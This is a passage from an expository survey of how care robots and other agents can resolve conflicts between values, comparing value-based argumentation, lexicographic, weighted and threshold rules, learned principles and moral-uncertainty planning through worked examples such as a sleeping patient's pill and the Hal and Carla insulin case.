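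| The link between goal and value | 4. Does the goal promote the value? | The pill is only a vitamin |
| The choice of action | Could another action 5. have the same consequences, 6. achieve the same goal, or 7. promote the same value? | The robot could ask the nurse |
| The effects on values | Does the action 8. demote the same value, 9. demote another value, 10. promote another value, or 11. rule out an action that would promote another value? | Waking her demotes autonomy |

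People can settle a dispute about the facts by checking them, but they may agree on the facts and still disagree about how important health and autonomy are. Atkinson and colleagues expect the seventh question to be useful in law but not in many other fields. For a care robot, it may be one of the most useful questions, since it leads to the idea of asking the nurse.

An opponent can use the tenth question to challenge the reason given for an action, even though the question seems to support the action itself. In the survey's example, a government says it wants speed cameras to save lives, and critics reply that it really wants to save money. The critics dispute only the government's motive, not the case for cameras. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later added a seventeenth question, which is whether somebody else could act in a way that changes the outcome. For instance, the woman might turn over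 and go back to sleep.

### Building arguments from beliefs and plans

A BDI agent already stores most of what it needs to build these arguments. Its plan library specifies what must be true before each plan and what will be true afterwards. Atkinson and colleagues add a record for each value that links it to a desire and gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much satisfying the desire promotes or demotes the value.

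Each belief also has a certainty from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), where 0 means that the agent has no opinion. An agent can assume a plan's preconditions, and so argue for the plan, as long as it doesn't believe they are false. But if it doesn't know that they are true, the plan is also open to the objection that they may be false.

This would help the AgentSpeak robot that rang the bell without checking the bedroom. It could still argue for ringing the bell on the assumption that the woman is awake, but it could also object that she may be asleep, which would give it a reason to check first.

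The agent generates arguments for its possible actions, uses the critical questions to raise objections, and decides which arguments to accept. Atkinson and colleagues propose that the accepted arguments form its intentions.

### When an attack succeeds

To decide which arguments to accept, they use a value-based argumentation framework. Bench-Capon introduced the idea in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* and worked it out more fully in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). A framework has five parts:

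- a finite set of arguments;
- a record of which arguments attack which others;
- a set of values;
- a function, val, that assigns one value to each argument;
- a set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own way.

An audience can be a person, a court or the agent itself. Argument *a* defeats argument *b* for an audience if *a* attacks *b* and the audience doesn't rank val(*b*) above val(*a*). An attack therefore fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, and succeeds if both arguments have the same value.

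Bench-Capon illustrates the point with a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would work and that its aim is good, and disagree only about which aim is more important. Each can then reasonably keep its own view after hearing the other's argument.

Once the audience has ranked the values, the agent can find the accepted arguments as follows:

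1. It deletes every attack that fails for this audience.
2. It accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, and deletes the rejected arguments.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no arguments are left.

This gives the agent one acceptable set of arguments unless arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle. In that case, there may be several acceptable sets or none.

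Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, because people can't choose whether a bottle is empty in the way they can choose whether life is more important than property.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal literature. Hal, who is diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and will die without some. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin at home, but she is out and Hal doesn't have permission to enter. There are three arguments:

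- **Necessity:** Hal may take the insulin, because he needs it to stay alive. The value is life.
- **Ownership:** Hal may not take it, because it belongs to Carla. The value is property.
- **Replacement:** Hal will compensate Carla by replacing the insulin, so he does not violate her rights. The value is property.

Ownership attacks necessity, and replacement attacks ownership. The table gives the accepted arguments with and without the offer to replace the insulin.

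| Ranking | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | Necessity, ownership | Necessity, replacement |
| Property above life | Ownership | Necessity, replacement |

If property ranks above life and Hal offers no replacement, the ownership argument defeats the necessity argument and he may not take the insulin. If the replacement argument is added, it attacks ownership successfully because the two have the same value, and nothing attacks it. Ownership is then rejected, which leaves necessity with no remaining attacker. Hal may therefore take the insulin even for an audience that ranks property above life.

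If life ranks higher, Hal may take the insulin with or without the offer. But no argument attacks the replacement argument, so this audience accepts it too. Whatever the ranking, Hal may take the insulin and has to replace it. Bench-Capon calls arguments that every audience accepts "objectively acceptable". They are useful to a robot that looks after several people, because it can act on them without deciding whose ranking is right. Checking for them can be slow, since ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings.

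In the upper left cell of the first table, necessity and ownership are both accepted, although one permits what the other forbids. The attack from ownership fails, but nothing defeats ownership itself. If every accepted argument became an intention, Hal would intend both to take the insulin and to leave it alone. In their survey, Atkinson and Bench-Capon deal with this by calling an argument like ownership "ineffective", meaning that the agent acknowledges it but doesn't act on it. Acknowledging the argument also keeps track of Carla's loss, which gives Hal a reason to make it up to her.

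### How new arguments change the verdict

Bench-Capon then adds arguments that other people might raise. The legal scholar George Christie thought that nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he can't afford to replace it. Christie concluded from this that Hal need not replace it even if he can. This argument is based on the value of life and attacks the argument that Hal must replace the insulin.

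Somebody could also object that Hal is endangering Carla's life by using her supply. This attacks necessity, and replacement attacks it in turn, because Carla is safe if she gets new insulin. Finally, Hal may know that Carla has plenty, in which case she was never in danger. Adding these arguments one at a time gives:

| Latest argument | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Hal will replace the insulin | May take it, must replace it | May take it, must replace it |
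| Nobody should die for being poor | May take it, need not replace it | May take it, must replace it |
| Carla's life is in danger | May not take it | May take it, must replace it |
| Carla has plenty | May take it, need not replace it | May take it, must replace it |

The third row is strange because Hal may save his own life only if property is more important than life. The danger to Carla has the same value as Hal's necessity, so it defeats necessity under either ranking unless another argument defeats it. Replacement could defeat it, but only if property, the value of replacement, ranks above life.

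The trouble comes partly from allowing each argument only one value, a restriction that *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) states explicitly. Replacing the insulin protects Carla's property and may also protect her life, but the framework classes the argument under property alone and provides no way to dispute that classification. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a logical language for arguing about whether accepting an argument promotes a given value.

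The last row depends on how much insulin Carla has. If nobody knows, one side can claim that she has plenty and the other that she doesn't. Both claims have the same value, truth, and they attack each other, so the ranking can't decide between them. An audience that ranks life first will then let Hal take the insulin only if it believes that Carla has enough.

In these examples, the verdict changes although the ranking stays the same. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute already agree on which arguments to consider, but a BDI agent has to produce the arguments from its own beliefs, plans and value records. If Hal were a robot with no information that Carla also needs insulin, it could not generate the argument about her life, however carefully it ranked its values. The same limitation applies when a language model writes the arguments, as in *ArgLLM-App* (2026), although people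 can edit those arguments and the program then revises its verdict.

### From single actions to whole plans

Hal's decision is about a single act, but most goals take several steps. An agent can sometimes reach such a goal by choosing one action at a time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show this with the puzzle of a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time, without leaving the chicken alone with either of the others. At one point he has to row the chicken back. He does so because Atkinson and Bench-Capon ranked the values so that bringing something back is less bad than returning to an earlier position in the puzzle. This ranking works well here, but a programmer who didn't know the solution might not have thought of it.

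Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, build arguments about whole plans instead. They describe the agent's world as a set of states connected by actions. In their modal logic, the formula □<sub>α</sub>*p* means that *p* will be true after action α. The agent can therefore test whether a sequence of actions achieves its goal by checking a formula such as □<sub>α</sub>□<sub>β</sub>*p*, which means *p* will be true after α and then β.

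They also label each action with the values it promotes or demotes. The agent has an argument for a plan if the plan contains an action that promotes a value, and a blocking argument against the plan if it contains an action that demotes one. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. As before, an attack fails if the attacked argument has the more important value.

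In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine. It ranks safety above its own good condition, and its good condition above a neighbour's privacy.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| By the normal path, crossing the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| By the normal path, crossing safely, then through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

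The robot takes the third route. Its argument from safety defeats both the objection about getting wet and the argument for the second route, which rests only on privacy. No argument supports the garden route.

Luo and colleagues prove that an argument with the most important value at stake always belongs to some acceptable set of arguments. But their method can ignore less important values even when they should count. Suppose we add a footbridge that is just as safe as the third route and keeps the robot dry. The safety arguments for the two routes defeat each other, and the objection about water is still too weak to defeat either. The method therefore counts both routes as optimal, although the footbridge is better in one respect and worse in none. (Under the most cautious definition of acceptance that Luo and colleagues consider, the method counts neither as optimal.) A lexicographic order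 would favor the footbridge, because it would break the tie on safety by comparing how well each route keeps the robot in good condition.

A plan that promotes no value can't be chosen either. If the robot could order the medicine by phone but the programmer had given that plan no value labels, the robot would have no argument for it and would walk through the water instead.

Luo and colleagues assume that the agent has only one goal, and leave agents with several goals to future work. Their method could help the care robot choose a route to the bedroom, but it doesn't cover the choice between delivering the medicine and charging.

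### When the amount matters

A ranking of values leaves out how much of each value is at stake. If the care robot ranks health above autonomy, no objection based on autonomy can defeat an argument for waking the woman to take a vitamin, however much she minds.

Atkinson and colleagues' value records include a number from −1 to 1, but their method uses only its sign. A desire that promotes health by 0.01 therefore supports an argument just as well as one that promotes it by 0.9, even though the size of the number could be used to distinguish a vitamin from an urgent drug.

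The results can be worse when both arguments have the same value. Suppose the dose is urgent and promotes health by 0.9, but waking the woman makes her lose some sleep, which demotes health by 0.05. The eighth critical question produces the objection that waking her is bad for her health. Because both arguments have the value of health, the attack succeeds under every ranking of the values, and the robot loses its argument for delivering the drug.

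The programmer could let the first argument attack the objection in return. The two would then defeat each other, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the larger benefit. To get the right result, it has to compare the sizes of the benefits.

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) treat each ethical principle as an assumption that other arguments can attack. They bring amounts into the arguments by attaching weights to the facts of the case, not to the principles.

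One example is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The risk to her health has a weight of 7, and her refusal has a weight of 9. The principle of acting for her benefit, combined with the risk, supports giving the medicine. The principle of respecting her autonomy, combined with the refusal, supports not giving it. Each action conflicts with the principle that supports the other action.

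In the version that Baldi and colleagues programmed, an argument is only as strong as the weakest fact it uses. Giving the medicine has a weight of 7, and not giving it has a weight of 9. The attack on each principle depends on both facts, so each attack has a weight of min(7, 9) = 7.

The user also sets an inconsistency budget, which is the weight of the heaviest attack that the program may ignore. With a budget of 0, there are two acceptable positions: one keeps the principle of acting for the patient's benefit and supports giving the medicine, while the other keeps respect for autonomy and supports not giving it. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore both attacks and keep both principles. It then supports both actions, but the robot can't do both, so somebody still has to choose.

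Baldi and colleagues slightly recommend not giving the medicine, because that action has a weight of 9 and giving the medicine has a weight of 7. The attacks do not affect this comparison because they are equally strong. The recommendation depends on whether a risk of 7 is really less than a refusal of 9, which is the same problem of scale that affects value weights. It also depends on the estimate of risk. They assume a risk of 7 for a patient whose condition has a severity of 90 per cent and whose mental capacity is reduced (80 per cent), but earlier in the paper they report a risk of 95 per cent for a patient with the same two scores. With that figure, giving the medicine would have a weight of 9.5, and the recommendation would reverse.

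They intend the program to show the conflict to a human operator, who can override its suggestion. The operator would need to know what the weights measure. The 9 represents how reluctant the patient is, and her reduced mental capacity affects the result only by raising the risk. A clinician would probably also ask whether she understands what she is refusing.

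## Should the more important value always win?

A robot that always put health first would override any patient's refusal, even of a minor drug. A robot that added up weighted scores might skip an urgent dose if skipping it preserved enough comfort. A programmer can instead set a minimum for the most important value and have the robot use the other values to choose among the plans that meet it. These three rules can lead to three different choices in the same situation.

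Suppose the woman is asleep at eight, and she can safely take her pill up to an hour late. The robot can wake her now, wait within that hour for her to get up, or leave the pill by her bed. The programmer has scored each plan from 0 to 10 on three values:

| Plan | Safety | Autonomy | Comfort | Weighted sum | Autonomy plus comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake her now | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 5 |
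| Wait within the safe period | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Leave the pill by the bed | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 20 |

Under a lexicographic order with safety first, the robot wakes her, because that option scores 9 for safety and the next best scores 8. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for comfort, it waits. Under a rule that requires a safety score of at least 5 and then picks the highest total for autonomy and comfort, it leaves the pill by the bed.

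### What each rule assumes

A programmer who puts safety first in a lexicographic order assumes that no gain in other values can make up for any loss of safety. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation "trumping". Andersson and Hsieh (2025) quote his definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, where any amount of the higher value, "no matter how small", is worth more than any amount of the lower one. This is plausible if the loss is a death, but here the robot gives up seven points of autonomy and five of comfort for one point of safety. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Dilemmas* makes a similar objection to ranking moral rules. Preventing harm often matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is mild and the promise is very important.

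The scores are estimates, so the one-point difference in safety may not be real. If waking her scored 7.9, the robot would wait. The programmer could group the scores into bands, so that everything from 8 to 10 counts as equally safe. Waking and waiting would then tie on safety, and the robot would wait. But the same problem returns at the edge of a band, where a plan that scores 7.9 loses to one that scores 8, however much better it is on other values.

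In a weighted sum, enough of one value can make up for a loss of any other. The exact weights matter little in this case. If autonomy and comfort keep their ratio of three to two, the robot waits whenever the safety weight is between about 0.32 and 0.86. At lower weights it leaves the pill by the bed, and at higher weights it wakes her. A weighted sum typically goes wrong by letting many small benefits outweigh a grave harm. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting an injury as −10 and a death as −100, which makes ten injuries exactly as bad as a death.

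Under the threshold rule, an agent must reach a minimum level of safety, and any safety beyond that adds nothing. The rule resembles satisficing consequentialism, the view that people may choose consequences that are good enough even if not the best. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) presents a formal model of this view. The model's agent has a minimum for every value and accepts a state of affairs only if that state meets every minimum. For example, someone who cares little about the taste of coffee will drink any cup, including one that someone with a higher minimum for taste would refuse.

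A minimum of 5 for all three values would rule out waking the woman, since that plan scores only 2 on autonomy. Waiting and leaving the pill would both pass, and Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between such options to future work. In their model a state also passes if nobody has assessed it on a value. If the programmer forgot to assess how the bell affects comfort, the robot would treat the bell as acceptable.

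Thresholds tend to go wrong by ignoring differences above the minimum. Leaving the pill is three points less safe than waiting, and only one point better for autonomy and two for comfort. The robot leaves the pill anyway, because safety above 5 doesn't count. The result also depends heavily on where the programmer sets the minimum. With a minimum of 6 the robot waits, and with 8.5 it wakes her. With 9.5 no plan qualifies, so the robot needs a fallback, such as calling the nurse or, like the BDI program ETHAN, choosing the least unethical plan.

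A simple fix is to exclude plans below the minimum and then compare the rest by a weighted sum that still includes safety. With a minimum of 5 and the original weights, the robot waits.

### Planning with ranked values

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies a lexicographic order to whole plans. It expresses a robot's values in linear temporal logic, where a formula can require a statement to be true throughout, at some point, at the next step, or until another statement becomes true. Values can therefore concern the order of events, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

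The programmer sorts the values into levels, Ω<sub>1</sub>, Ω<sub>2</sub> and so on, with the most important first. To compare two plans, the planner works out what would happen under each and lists the values that each plan satisfies. It then looks for the first level at which the lists differ. Plan π<sub>2</sub> is better than plan π<sub>1</sub> if, at that level *k*,

Sat(Ω<sub>*k*</sub>, π<sub>1</sub>) ⊂ Sat(Ω<sub>*k*</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>),

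which means that π<sub>2</sub> satisfies every value that π<sub>1</sub> does and at least one more. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that only counts the values each plan satisfies at that level.

They show why levels are necessary with a robot that has two values, not killing humans and not leaving the door open. Suppose it can satisfy only one of them. Without levels, leaving the door open would be no better than killing somebody, because each plan satisfies one value and fails the other.

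The care robot's programmer could put F(taken ∧ ¬overdue) at the first level, so that the woman takes her pill before it is overdue, and G¬woken at the second, so that the robot never wakes her. The planner treats the effects of actions as certain, so we assume that she always gets up within the hour and that a pill by the bed may stay there.

| Plan | Pill taken in time | Never wakes her |
|---|---|---|
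| Wake her now | Yes | No |
| Wait within the safe period | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the pill by the bed | Not guaranteed | Yes |

The robot now waits, although safety still comes first. Because a pill is either in time or overdue, waking her and waiting tie on safety, so the robot can choose between them based on her sleep. The programmer has in effect set a threshold by defining "overdue". Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that plans satisfy by degree. Here it helps to ignore degrees of lateness, as long as an hour is the right limit.

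The two ways of comparing plans give different results when values at the same level conflict. Suppose two residents have fallen, and the first level contains a separate value for helping each within five minutes. The robot can reach only one in time. Under the first method, neither plan is better, because neither satisfies everything the other does, and lower values cannot decide between them. Under counting, the plans tie with one value each, so the robot compares them at the next level. It might then help the resident it can reach without crossing a freshly mopped floor.

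Grandi and colleagues add the robot's own goals as a further level. A number μ, which they call the degree of morality, sets this level's position. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, its second is never to annoy anyone, and its goal is to arrive without delay.

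| Position of the goal | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| After both values (μ = 3) | Asks | Asks |
| Between them (μ = 2) | Sounds the horn | Asks |
| Before both (μ = 1) | Sounds the horn | Sounds the horn |

For an urgent delivery, the programmer could lower μ from 3 to 2. Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing μ = 1, since the goal would then override safety. Unlike BOID's social and selfish types, a robot with μ = 2 will pursue its goal if doing so causes annoyance, but not if it causes danger.

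Comparing two given plans takes little computation, and the robot can always identify the value or set of values that made one better. Finding the best plan is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that even detecting that no plan satisfies every value is PSPACE-complete, which means no fast general method is known for it. They had not yet tested the planner on a robot.

### Learning from cases what outweighs what

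Experts may be able to judge particular cases without being able to state weights or a ranking. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot whose priorities come from such judgments. The robot has seven duties, such as avoiding harm to the patient, benefiting her, respecting her autonomy and keeping itself ready for work. For each situation, a decision tree scores every action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction.

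A program called GenEth learns how to compare these scores:

1. Ethicists consider pairs of actions and say which is preferable. GenEth uses only cases on which they agree.
2. For each pair, it records how much better or worse the preferable action is on each duty.
3. It starts with very low minimum differences, so that any action would count as preferable to any other.
4. It raises the minimums until they exclude every wrong answer but still allow every right one.

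The result is a list of ten clauses, and one action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one of them. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better at avoiding harm, no worse at preventing prolonged immobility, at most one point worse at honouring commitments and at most two points worse at doing good. It can be any amount worse for autonomy.

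In the main example, the patient has refused her medicine after a reminder. The robot can warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer straight away, go back to its waiting position, or charge its battery, which is already full. These actions have the following scores on the duties that separate them:

| Action | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
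| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to position | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot warns her. Warning scores the same as notifying on every duty except autonomy, where it scores higher. It also beats returning to position because it scores two points higher on avoiding harm, which outweighs its lower scores on doing good and autonomy. Liao and colleagues turn the scores and clauses into arguments, so the robot can explain which clause decided its choice.

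Two of the clauses, on readiness and doing good, show how such a principle differs from fixed weights. If two actions are equal on everything else, a lead of one point on doing good outweighs a deficit of up to three on readiness. But a lead of at least three on readiness outweighs a deficit of up to two on doing good. So when the difference in readiness is exactly three, each action can count as preferable to the other. In that case, Liao and colleagues conclude that neither is ethically preferable.

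The same two clauses can also lead in a circle. Suppose three actions differ only as follows:

| Action | Readiness | Doing good |
|---|---|---|
| Charge fully | 2 | −1 |
| Charge briefly | 0 | 0 |
| Sit with her | −2 | 1 |

Sitting with her is preferable to charging briefly, and charging briefly is preferable to charging fully, because in each case one point of good outweighs two of readiness. But charging fully is preferable to sitting with her, because it leads by four points on readiness. The robot chooses by sorting its actions, so when preferences form a circle like this, its choice could depend on the order in which it compares them. A programmer should check a learned principle for such circles before using it.

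Relying on cases where ethicists agree also limits what the robot can learn. It will reproduce their verdicts in those cases, but they would probably disagree about the difficult mornings, and there the robot has to extrapolate. The woman's own priorities affect its decisions only if the ethicists took them into account.

### What the robot still owes

Once the robot has chosen by any of these methods, the values that lost have no further effect. This can be a mistake if they still give the robot a reason to do something. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes requirements that are outweighed from requirements that are cancelled. If the doctor withdraws the prescription, this cancels the robot's duty to deliver the pill. If the robot wakes the woman because the dose is urgent, the urgency outweighs her wish to sleep, but her wish was still a good reason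 not to wake her. A program that deletes the losing goal treats these two cases alike.

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a conflict between obligations is more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. People give up a belief when they discover that it is false, but an obligation that someone rightly fails to meet can survive the decision, and regret is then appropriate. Fives (2024) objects that this argument needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was defeated.

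The idea that obligations can conflict also faces a logical objection. Suppose the robot ought to give the woman her pill now and ought to let her sleep. If it ought to do each, it seems to follow that it ought to do both. But it must be able to do whatever it ought to do, and it can't do both. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting the step from "each" to "both", which he called agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, finds it too crude to reject the step in every case. If the robot ought to bring the pill and ought to bring a glass of water, it surely ought to bring both. Beirlaen therefore allows the step only when the agent can do both.

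The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument, which does not use agglomeration. If letting her sleep means not giving her the pill, and the robot ought to let her sleep, then it ought not to give her the pill. But it also ought to give her the pill, so giving it is both obligatory and forbidden. A defender of Williams has to either deny that an obligation extends to everything that fulfilling it involves, or accept that an act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

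Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that such conflicts don't show that the rules are inconsistent. She counts rules as consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The care robot's rules could pass this test, because the woman might always be awake when her pill was due. Passing it doesn't help the robot on a morning when she is asleep. But as the philosopher Patricia Greenspan explains, Marcus adds a second-order principle to avoid conflicts. The robot could ask the woman the evening before whether it may wake her, or ask the clinic to move the dose to nine.

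Marcus holds that an agent in a real dilemma is guilty whatever it does. Greenspan finds this implausible for a doctor who has two patients equally in need and can save only one. The question matters because guilt can serve as evidence that dilemmas exist. Nair (2015) gives the argument in *Moral dilemmas* that guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have acted otherwise, and that in some hard choices it is appropriate whatever the agent does. Against this, *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes guilt from other things a person may owe. Someone who rightly breaks a promise may have to explain, apologise or compensate for the loss, but this doesn't show that breaking it was wrong.

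An engineer can leave the question of guilt open, because both sides accept that the robot may owe an explanation or amends. The robot should record which value it set aside and for whom. If it wakes the woman, it can tell her why and postpone the vacuuming so that she can rest later. A planner of the kind Grandi and colleagues propose already has the information for this record, since it lists the values that each plan satisfies. A robot that chooses by a weighted sum would need to keep the separate scores as well as the total.

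### When values have no common measure

The weighted sum also assumes that two plans are always either equally good or one better than the other. Ruth Chang disputes this. In *Incommensurability (and incomparability)* (2013), she describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure". A standard test for them is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, such as one with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. But that seems wrong, so the two original careers are not equally good.

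We can try this on the care robot by adding a plan in which a neighbour checks on the woman at nine. Suppose this plan scores 7 for safety, 10 for autonomy and 9 for comfort. Its weighted sum is 3.5 + 3 + 1.8 = 8.3, the same as for waiting. The robot now dims the hall light, which raises the comfort score for waiting from 8 to 8.1 and its total to 8.32. By the weighted sum, waiting is now the better plan. If a dimmed light shouldn't settle whether a neighbour enters the woman's home, the two plans were not equally good.

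Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that they are still comparable, she considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. We can imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. If one small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, he is also comparable to every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

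Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that in such cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Andersson and Hsieh report counterexamples to a principle that Broome's argument depends on, but there are other arguments for vagueness. The robot's designer does not have to choose between parity and vagueness, because on both views it would be wrong to treat waiting and asking the neighbour as exactly equal.

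Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a definition that is easier to use in a program. One option is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. The robot could then let the woman's preference decide between plans that are on a par, without claiming that her choice is better for everyone.

### When moral theories disagree

So far the programmer has known roughly what each plan would lead to. Kolker and colleagues consider agents that are uncertain both about outcomes and about which moral theory is right. Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies what the agent will do in each state at each time, up to a fixed time limit. The model replaces the usual single reward with several moral theories. One might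 be based on the total harm to people, and another only on whether the agent has broken the law. Stakeholders rank the theories, and ties are allowed.

The agent evaluates policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It considers how its decision would look in hindsight under each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives. It will have no reason to regret researching the drug, even if the research fails, because the risk was acceptable when it decided.

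Kolker and colleagues turn this into a calculation:

1. For each policy, the agent lists the possible courses of events and their probabilities.
2. A theory objects to a course of events if another policy could have turned out better by that theory and also had the better expected result beforehand.
3. The agent disregards an objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the courses of events that meet with objections, counting each one once for every theory that objects. The total is the policy's non-acceptability.
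5. It chooses a policy with the lowest total.

(This follows their verbal definition. Their formula counts every attacking argument separately, so one theory could count several times against the same outcome.)

They test the method on the insulin case, with probabilities added. Hal's next supply arrives in 200 minutes. Without insulin, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each ten-minute step, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance once he has taken hers. He may also get caught on the way. One theory counts only Hal's welfare, one counts only Carla's, one forbids stealing, and one permits it with compensation. In the table, expected welfare closer to zero is better.

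| Theories and ranking | Hal's expected welfare | Carla's expected welfare | Non-acceptability | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | Steal |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | Steal |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | Steal |
| Hal and compensation, both above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | Steal, leave the larger payment |

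When Hal and Carla rank equally, Hal takes the insulin because his life is in greater danger. Adding the ban on stealing doesn't change this, but he would have something to regret in more of the outcomes. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability falls part of the way back when he can compensate Carla. However, that run also ranks Hal above Carla, and without any rule about stealing, this ranking alone reduced non-acceptability by 0.109, more than the 0.090 drop in the run with compensation. The results therefore don't show that compensation made the policy more acceptable.

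A policy can also score zero when someone has grounds for complaint. When Carla ranks first, Hal has to wait at home with a high risk of dying, and the policy scores zero because his objections no longer count. The robot would need a separate record of what it owed him.

The method also ignores how bad an outcome is. Suppose the care robot gives equal rank to a theory about health and one that forbids waking the woman. If it waits, there is a 10 per cent chance that she will sleep through the safe period and come to harm. Waiting then has a non-acceptability of 0.1, while waking her has 1 because it always breaks the rule. The robot therefore waits, whether the harm would be a headache or death. If the programmer ranks health first, the objection to waking her no longer counts, and the robot will wake her to avoid even a tiny chance of a headache.

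Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm for small problems that need ethical scrutiny. The test had only 286 combinations of state and time and took less than a tenth of a second, but they expect the computation to grow exponentially.

### Matching the rule to the conflict

Before applying any rule, the robot should look for an option that avoids the conflict. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who values both frugality and quality. The two values conflict when a flimsy table costs $100 and a sturdy one costs $200. But if the sturdy table is half price, buying it promotes both. By contrast, any action that promotes a free market economy demotes a regulated one, so these values inherently conflict. By the robot's scores, waiting is like buying the sturdy table at half price, because it respects her sleep and barely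 reduces safety.

If a conflict remains, a minimum safety requirement is a good way to guard against grave or irreversible harm, provided that somebody can say how much risk is acceptable. For example, a clinician can say how late a dose may be, and the robot can then weigh everyday matters such as noise and convenience when choosing among the plans that meet that limit. Weighting works best when the losses are small and fall on the person who benefits. It is harder to defend when one resident is injured for the sake of another's comfort.

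Lexicographic order suits prohibitions that the robot can normally obey in several ways, such as never giving one resident another's medicine. Many plans will tie on such a rule, so the lower values can decide between them. Lexicographic order is a poor choice for a value with fine degrees, because ties are rare and the lower values almost never affect the decision. Learned clauses are useful where experts agree about cases but can't express their judgments as weights. If the people who must approve the robot disagree about moral theories, hypothetical retrospection at least shows which outcomes are objectionable under each theory. The robot would still need a minimum standard for serious harm, because this method gives little weight to the severity of an outcome.

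### What to do on a tie

If the programmer gives safety, autonomy and comfort equal weight, waiting and leaving the pill by the bed tie at 25 points each. The tie may only reflect a lack of information. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, notes that some apparent dilemmas arise only because the agent is ignorant or mistaken about its situation. If the robot learned that the woman often forgets pills left by her bed, the safety score of 5 for leaving the pill there would fall, which would break the tie. The robot should therefore check its facts first, if there is time.

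When checking doesn't help, the robot should prefer the plan that keeps more options open. While it waits, it can still leave the pill or wake her later in the hour, but it cannot undo waking her. If both plans leave the same options open, her preference should decide. If that doesn't settle it, the robot can choose by cost, as Kolker and colleagues do among equally acceptable policies.

Ranking values cannot settle a tie between people. If two residents have fallen and are in equal danger, the same value supports helping each. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist say that the robot's duty is then to help one or the other. It may go to whoever is nearer if that lets it reach the second resident sooner. Otherwise, a random choice gives each the same chance. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, but a fixed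 rule such as choosing by room number would be no more ethical. Whichever resident it helps first, the robot should go to the other next or call for help.

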